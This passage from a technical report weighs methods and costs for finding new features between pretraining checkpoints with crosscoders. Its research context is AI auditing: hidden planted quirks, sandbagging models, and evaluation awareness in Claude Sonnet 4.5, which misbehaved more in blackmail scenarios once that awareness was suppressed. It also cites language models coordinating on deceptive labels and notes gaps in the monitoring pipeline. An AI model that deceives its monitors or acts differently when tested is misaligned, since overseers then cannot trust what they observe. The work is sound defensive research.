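A random sample of discarded latents will contain few of the most suspicious ones, so it makes sense to draw a second sample from latents that either narrowly failed one filter or passed latent scaling but failed the norm cutoff. The two samples need separate error rates because the second was chosen to contain more mistakes. Neither sample will include features that the dictionary never learned.

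### False alarms among thousands of latents

A test that rarely gives a false alarm can still produce a long list of them. Applied to all 16,384 latents in a dictionary, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate will flag about 164 by chance if none is really new. Suppose instead that 50 are new and the test detects 80 percent of them:

| | New latents flagged | False alarms | Share of the list that is false |
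|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40 | 163 | 80% |
| Same test repeated on fresh text | 32 | about 2 | 5% |

Repeating the test on text not used in the first selection removes nearly all the false alarms, but loses eight more real latents. It also corrects the measured effects. Chance in the first sample tends to inflate the largest effects among the 16,384 latents, so these will usually look smaller on new text. The text should be split by document, because neighbouring passages from one document tend to share the same chance peculiarities.

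The strictest alternative is to divide an overall 5 percent error rate by the number of latents, which requires a p-value below 0.000003 for each one. This nearly eliminates false alarms but would lose many real latents with modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more suitable for triage because it limits the expected share of false entries on the list. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which

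$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

With m = 16,384 and q = 0.1, the fortieth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00024 for the list to contain 40 latents. On average, no more than about a tenth of the list should be false positives if the tests are independent or related in fairly simple ways.

Fresh text removes errors due to sampling, but not those built into the dictionary. A shared feature that an L1 penalty has erased from the earlier checkpoint will look exclusive on any text. Training the crosscoder again with new random seeds catches some of these errors, depending on how many runs a latent must appear in. In this invented example, a real latent appears in each run 60 percent of the time and a false one 10 percent of the time:

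| Rule for three runs | Real latents kept | False latents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Present in at least one | 94% | 27% |
| Present in at least two | 65% | 3% |
| Present in all three | 22% | 0.1% |

Someone looking for a dangerous capability would use the first rule and accept the extra reading, while someone charting the growth of grammar could use the second. The table's figures depend on errors being independent between runs. But a bias in the training method can produce the same false latent in every run, so agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it looks. A null comparison is still necessary.

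### How closely planted quirks resemble pretraining

Most planted quirks come from brief fine-tuning on one subject. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes the quirks unusually easy to find. They trained small OLMo and Gemma models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

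The results still depended heavily on the training method. Szablewski and colleagues' tools included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly on it, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. Quirks were also often harder to find when they were added during OLMo's normal preference training, a later stage that teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages, such as pretraining, to be even harder to find, though they didn't test this.

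Their study didn't include crosscoders, and its sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal, so it doesn't show how much Delta-Crosscoder's results would fall. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether results on implanted quirks apply to behaviours that arise naturally. Diluting the quirk with ordinary text isn't a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two and easier to find in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

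*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should show the planted behaviour reliably and keep its general abilities. According to its table of earlier work, the study that introduced the bad-advice models reported no check on whether their activations still look natural. If fine-tuning left an obvious trace, a crosscoder could find it and still miss a behaviour that developed normally. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools across several hidden behaviours and training methods, which makes it harder for a tool to succeed by detecting one such trace.

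Pretraining also differs from all these tests in how much changes. A narrow quirk may involve one or two latents while the rest of the model stays almost the same, but thousands of features can form between two early checkpoints, some of them gradually and while their directions are changing. Selecting the top three latents would make little sense for such checkpoints, even with a perfect ranking.

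A closer test would plant a known feature during pretraining. Starting from a saved checkpoint of a model with public training data, such as OLMo, a researcher could continue training two copies on the same text, except that one copy's text would use an invented word ending to mark plural nouns in a small share of sentences. Comparing each copy with the starting checkpoint should produce a latent for the ending only for the copy trained on the altered text. Varying the share of altered sentences and saving checkpoints along the way would show how strongly the model must learn the ending before the procedure detects it.

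Until someone runs such a test, subject-verb agreement offers a rougher check, because Bayazit and colleagues have already described latents that influence agreement while Pythia-1B is learning it. If a procedure leaves all of these latents off the shortlist, even when agreement is the chosen behaviour, it needs fixing before anyone uses it to find something unexpected.

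## Drawing up the shortlist and counting the human hours

By this stage each latent has scores for how one-sided it is, how much behaviour changes when it is removed, and how well a label describes it. These scores often disagree, so the shortlist depends on how they are combined. It also depends on how many hours reviewers have, and over a whole training run those hours cost far more than the computing.

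### Combining the scores

The simplest method applies the tests in sequence and drops a latent at its first failure. This saves compute because each test runs only on latents that passed the previous one, and anyone can look up which test removed a latent. But losses compound across tests. If four tests each keep 90 percent of the latents that matter, and their errors are independent, only about 66 percent of those latents reach the reader.

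Adding up ranks avoids the cutoffs. Minder and colleagues did this with their two latent-scaling ratios, and it extends to other scores. Here are four invented latents from a list of 200, where rank 1 is the highest and a language model has ranked the labels by how concerning they seem:

| Latent | Exclusivity | Causal effect | Label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns formed from verbs | 12 | 8 | 60 | 80 |
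| Technical prose | 45 | 50 | 55 | 150 |
| Line breaks | 30 | 3 | 190 | 223 |
| Instructions hidden in code comments | 70 | 200 | 1 | 271 |

The last latent has the most worrying label of the 200, but the rank sum puts it at the bottom, below a latent that is middling on every score. Its effect may be zero only because no test prompt contained a code comment. Requiring a rank in the top 100 on every score would drop it too. Rank sums also count the same evidence twice when two scores are nearly the same calculation, as decoder norm and the error ratio are in a BatchTopK dictionary.

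Quotas give each score its own places on the shortlist. With time to read 50 latents, a reader might take the 15 most exclusive, the 15 with the largest effects, the 10 with the most concerning labels, 5 with large effects and poor labels, and 5 drawn at random from the discards. When a latent qualifies twice, the spare place goes to the next-ranked latent. The quota sizes are arbitrary, and a quota fills up even when nothing in its category deserves attention. But the reading time is fixed in advance, and a latent with a concerning label still gets read even if it has no measured effect.

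*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives examples on both sides of the choice, using finished models. Jiralerspong and Bricken flagged latents by their labels, then steered them, and found one in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference from the other model that they had not known about. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Other latents, such as one for conflicts involving Native Americans, had clear labels but no consistent effect under steering. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these are finer-grained or merely correlated parts of broader latents. They may be right, but a strict filter on effects would have removed these latents before anyone could assess them.

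Filters in sequence are good enough for charting the growth of grammar, but quotas are safer when watching for unfamiliar behaviour.

### What the reader sees

A reader needs all the evidence about a latent on one page. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gave annotators the tokens that activated each latent most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and passages marked with activation strengths. The annotators described each latent and rated its interpretability and complexity from 0 to 100. Interpretability averaged 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 62.3 for latents chosen for their role in subject-verb agreement. Choosing latents by their causal role may therefore make a shortlist easier to interpret as well as more relevant, though this result comes from a fully trained 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

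The order of the page matters because a plausible label can stop a reader from looking further. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking automated labels in which the reader studies the activating passages before comparing them with the labels. The tool draws 20 passages per latent, five from each quarter of the activation range, and outlines recurring strings of words. It then shows labels from three language models, grouping the phrases they agree on, followed by the scores.

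A page for a crosscoder latent could follow the same order:

1. Twenty activating passages from the whole range, beside ten similar passages on which the latent is inactive.
2. The words that the latent makes more or less likely, listed separately for each checkpoint.
3. The automated label, its detection score, and the label of the closest latent in the previous dictionary.
4. The decoder norms, the latent-scaling ratios and the measured effects.

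The reader writes a description after the second item and sees the rest afterwards.

It also helps if readers can re-sort the list. The tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent a row with its activation rate, the model's error rate on the texts that activate it, and a button that opens its detailed page. For pretraining, the equivalent of the error-rate column would be the average change in loss between the two checkpoints on the tokens that activate the latent.

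### The decision and the second reader

It is better to ask the reader what should happen to a latent next than to ask whether it is interesting, which is too vague to produce consistent answers. The reader can dismiss the latent and give a reason, record it as a real change that needs no action, or send it for further experiments. A fourth answer, "unsure", keeps a tired reader from guessing. Kim and colleagues also offer this answer, but their tool leaves the unsure cases to a classifier. On a safety shortlist, unsure cases should go to another person.

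In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters worked together to examine 30 random latents from each dictionary. According to the paper, mistakes were still to be expected in both directions, with raters being overconfident about latents that have several meanings and missing abstract ones. Working together also hides disagreement, so two raters should judge each latent separately before discussing it.

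What to do with two separate answers depends on which error is worse. Suppose a list of 134 latents contains 4 that deserve investigation, and each reader independently flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest:

| Who must flag a latent | Important latents caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, working alone | 3.2 | 13 |
| Either of two readers | 3.8 | 25 |
| Both readers | 2.6 | 1.3 |

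Letting either reader send a latent forward suits the search for a dangerous capability. Both readers should agree before anyone publishes a claim that training added a particular feature, or dismisses a latent with a worrying label or a large unexplained effect. One reader is enough for other decisions. Real readers are less independent than this example assumes, especially if they trained together or saw the same label first.

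Raw agreement is a poor measure of whether the readers share a standard. If each flags 10 percent of the latents at random, they still agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. With 90 percent observed agreement, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. That is only moderate, and a reason to discuss some examples before continuing.

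### Machine time

Bayazit and colleagues roughly estimate that a crosscoder for two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model takes 6 hours on one A100 GPU, and one for three checkpoints takes 12. Comparing 100 successive pairs would therefore take about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200 at an assumed $2 an hour.

A rough count of arithmetic operations shows how this grows. Running a model with N parameters as far as its middle layer takes about N operations per token. A dictionary with m latents and activations of width d has 2dm weights per checkpoint, and training takes about six operations per weight per token. For C checkpoints and T tokens, the total is

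$$C\,T\,(N + 12\,d\,m)$$

For Pythia-1B, N is 1 billion and 12dm is 0.4 billion, so most of the work is running the model. Scaling the 6-hour estimate by this formula gives:

| Change from the one-billion-parameter case | Operations | A100-hours per pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 6 |
| Dictionary eight times as wide | 3× | 18 |
| All 16 layers, one dictionary each | 6× | 36 |
| 7 billion parameters, with d and m both doubled | 6× | 37 |

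These estimates are probably too low. The formula gives 9 hours for three checkpoints, while Bayazit and colleagues report 12. For two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100 GPUs for about 24 hours to collect activations, and one H100 for 24 hours to train each crosscoder. That is about 96 GPU-hours for one crosscoder, on faster hardware and with a quarter as much text, though with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters and suggest processing each checkpoint separately, then combining the results.

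Storing activations would avoid computing them twice for most checkpoints, which appear in two successive pairs. Activations for 400 million tokens at a width of 2,048 take up about 1.6 terabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per number.

Reusing one dictionary for every checkpoint would save more time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looking for deliberately underperforming models used a single existing dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B and two models fine-tuned from it, because training others would have taken too long. Reuse is reasonable after light fine-tuning but not across pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* trained a dictionary on Pythia-160M's final output vectors and found that it failed to reconstruct those of early checkpoints.

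Labelling costs more than training. At the 2024 prices given earlier, labelling and scoring 100 dictionaries of 16,384 latents costs about $21,000, while labelling only 134 candidates from each costs about $175. Using the largest models raises the cost further. Jiralerspong and Bricken made about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each experiment, or roughly four per latent.

### Human time

If reading one latent takes five minutes, the 134 candidates in Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary would take about 11 hours and the 3,176 in its L1 dictionary about 265. For 100 checkpoint pairs, the totals would be about 1,100 and 26,500 hours. The longer list would occupy nearly 15 people for a year, at 1,800 working hours each. At an assumed $70 an hour, even the shorter list would cost about $78,000, several times as much as the machine time and labelling combined.

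The five minutes is an assumption, and no published study appears to have timed people reading crosscoder latents. The measured times come from image models:

- **15 seconds** to judge whether a description fits, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which paid crowdworkers five cents for each judgement.
- **30 seconds** to describe a neuron in one sentence from the image regions that activate it, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which collected three descriptions for each neuron.
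- **12.5 minutes** per latent in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), where participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two latents and predict how strongly each would respond to 16 patches in each of ten images.

The figures vary fiftyfold mostly because the tasks differed. A crowdworker can name a picture of water at a glance, but the reader of a shortlist has to compare passages, look at two sets of promoted words and decide whether something is new. Text also takes longer to absorb than images. The last figure is therefore probably the closest guide, although much of that time went to scoring 160 patches for each latent.

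| Time per latent | 134 candidates, 100 pairs | 3,176 candidates, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 110 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 5 minutes | 1,100 hours | 26,500 hours |
| 12.5 minutes | 2,800 hours | 66,200 hours |

A single average also hides how the time is spent. Suppose a reader spends one minute on each of 134 latents, 15 minutes on each of the 20 most promising and two hours investigating each of the best 5. The total is about 17 hours, but the five investigations take 10 of them, so shortening the list would save little.

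Reusing 70 percent of the labels would cut the 1,100 hours to about 335, but this estimate is very optimistic. Labels carry over mostly for shared latents, so reuse may save almost no time on a shortlist of exclusive latents. It saves more when the list includes shared latents whose effects have changed.

The number of candidates is even less certain than the time per latent, because both counts come from one chat-tuning comparison. In pretraining, the number would probably vary greatly from pair to pair. If 10 early pairs returned 2,000 candidates each and 90 later ones returned 30 each, reviewing them at five minutes per latent would take about 1,900 hours, 88 percent of them on the early pairs. Capping each list at 50 would reduce the total to 267 hours. Most candidates from the early pairs would then go unreviewed, which may be acceptable because models that can barely form a sentence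 are unlikely to have a hidden dangerous capability.

### Saving time without losing the warning

A warning is most useful while developers can still change the training run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, with one comparison a day and one reader who works eight hours every day. Each comparison takes 11 hours to read, so the backlog grows by about three hours a day. When training ends, the reader is about 40 working days behind. Reading the newest comparison first keeps some warnings timely, but the reader may never get to the older lists.

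Comparing checkpoints only every ten days lets the reader keep up, but a new feature then waits five days on average before anyone could see it. If the team returns to a checkpoint from before the feature appeared, it also loses that much training. Making a tenth as many comparisons cuts total reading time by less than nine-tenths, because distant checkpoints differ more. Ten lists of 300 latents would take 250 hours to read. The team would also miss short-lived features that come and go between comparisons.

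A program can compute activation similarity and prediction divergence at every checkpoint without a dictionary, and request a crosscoder only after an unusual jump. This adds almost no delay in detecting large changes, but it might miss a rare feature, which barely moves the average. It helps to also track the most extreme tokens and to read a few randomly chosen checkpoint pairs that showed no jump. Task accuracy is a worse trigger because it can level off while the model is still changing.

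A language model can read the list first, in minutes. If it passes ten latents per pair to a person who spends five minutes on each latent, 100 pairs take that person about 83 hours. But the model may miss whatever the labeller missed, especially if the same model does both jobs. Kim and colleagues describe this as a self-referential loop, and cite work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. That possibility matters most when the first reader is closely related to the model under examination.

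Their remedy is to train a classifier on a small number of human judgements and apply it to all 16,384 latents of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. People first judge a small set of typical cases, then the cases the classifier is least certain about, and finally those on which it disagrees with two classifiers of other kinds. They answer one question at a time: whether two similar latents split a concept arbitrarily, whether a latent's label fits, and, if it doesn't, whether the label or the latent is at fault.

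This is a good way to find unreliable labels. It is less suited to finding important latents, because the classifier that judges labels uses only label scores, agreement between labellers and activation statistics. A dangerous latent and a harmless one can look identical by those measures. For triage, it is best used to decide which labels need human review before the label quota is filled.

### What laboratories report

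Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, has a section on how internal representations changed during training. It covers two methods, one based on internal activations and one called logit diff amplification. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in this work to follow the growth of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

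The Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model's recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour. The relevant features were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model spoke much less about being tested and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

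This is the clearest published example of training comparisons leading to a safety finding. But recognising a staged blackmail scenario is something a capable assistant does, so the result is only indirect evidence about pretraining. In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely to distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. Both findings concern a single property, evaluation awareness, that researchers can look for by name. No laboratory appears to have published how many latents its staff read, how long they took, or the results of repeating a crosscoder triage through pretraining.

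Logit diff amplification needs no dictionary. It exaggerates the change between two checkpoints and samples text from the result:

$$\ell^{\text{amp}} = \ell^{\text{late}} + \alpha\left(\ell^{\text{late}} - \ell^{\text{early}}\right)$$

ℓ stands for the logits and α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful continuation from 0.0001 to 0.001. A tester would need about 1,000 samples to see it once. With α = 2, and the other options unchanged relative to each other, the continuation's probability becomes about 0.09, or one sample in 11. The method also exaggerates accidental differences, so testers still need to check the unmodified model for any behaviour it brings out.

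### When a method without a dictionary is enough

On narrow fine-tuning, simpler methods do about as well as crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues report that the Activation Difference Lens roughly matched Delta-Crosscoder on false facts and bad advice, tied with it at a perfect score on the word-guessing game, and did better on the cat preference learned from numbers.

The conditions weren't equal, since only the lens had an agent that could query the model. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and identifying the general topic was enough for a 2, so similar scores can mean that both methods produced fairly vague answers.

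Szablewski and colleagues' results with sparse autoencoders are less favourable to dictionaries. They kept the 150 latents whose activation had changed most, and their results were weak even though the language model judging the labels was given the quirk to look for, an advantage no real reader has. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* makes a similar case against relying on dictionaries, and Diff Mining recovers many planted topics from word scores alone.

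None of these comparisons used pretraining checkpoints, which are harder for simple methods because an average difference mixes together everything that changed between two early checkpoints. A dictionary separates these changes and can show when each began to matter.

It makes sense to use the simple methods often and the crosscoder less often. For a one-billion-parameter run with 100 saved checkpoints, a program could compute prediction differences and amplified samples at every checkpoint. Twenty crosscoder comparisons, placed partly at fixed intervals and partly where those signals jump, would take about 120 A100-hours. Reading 50 latents from each comparison at five minutes apiece would take 83 hours, and two two-hour investigations per comparison would add 80. One person could do the reading and investigations in about a month. If the fixed quotas keep turning up latents that need investigation,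 the quotas are too small, and it would be better to use the next hours to read further down those lists than to add checkpoints.
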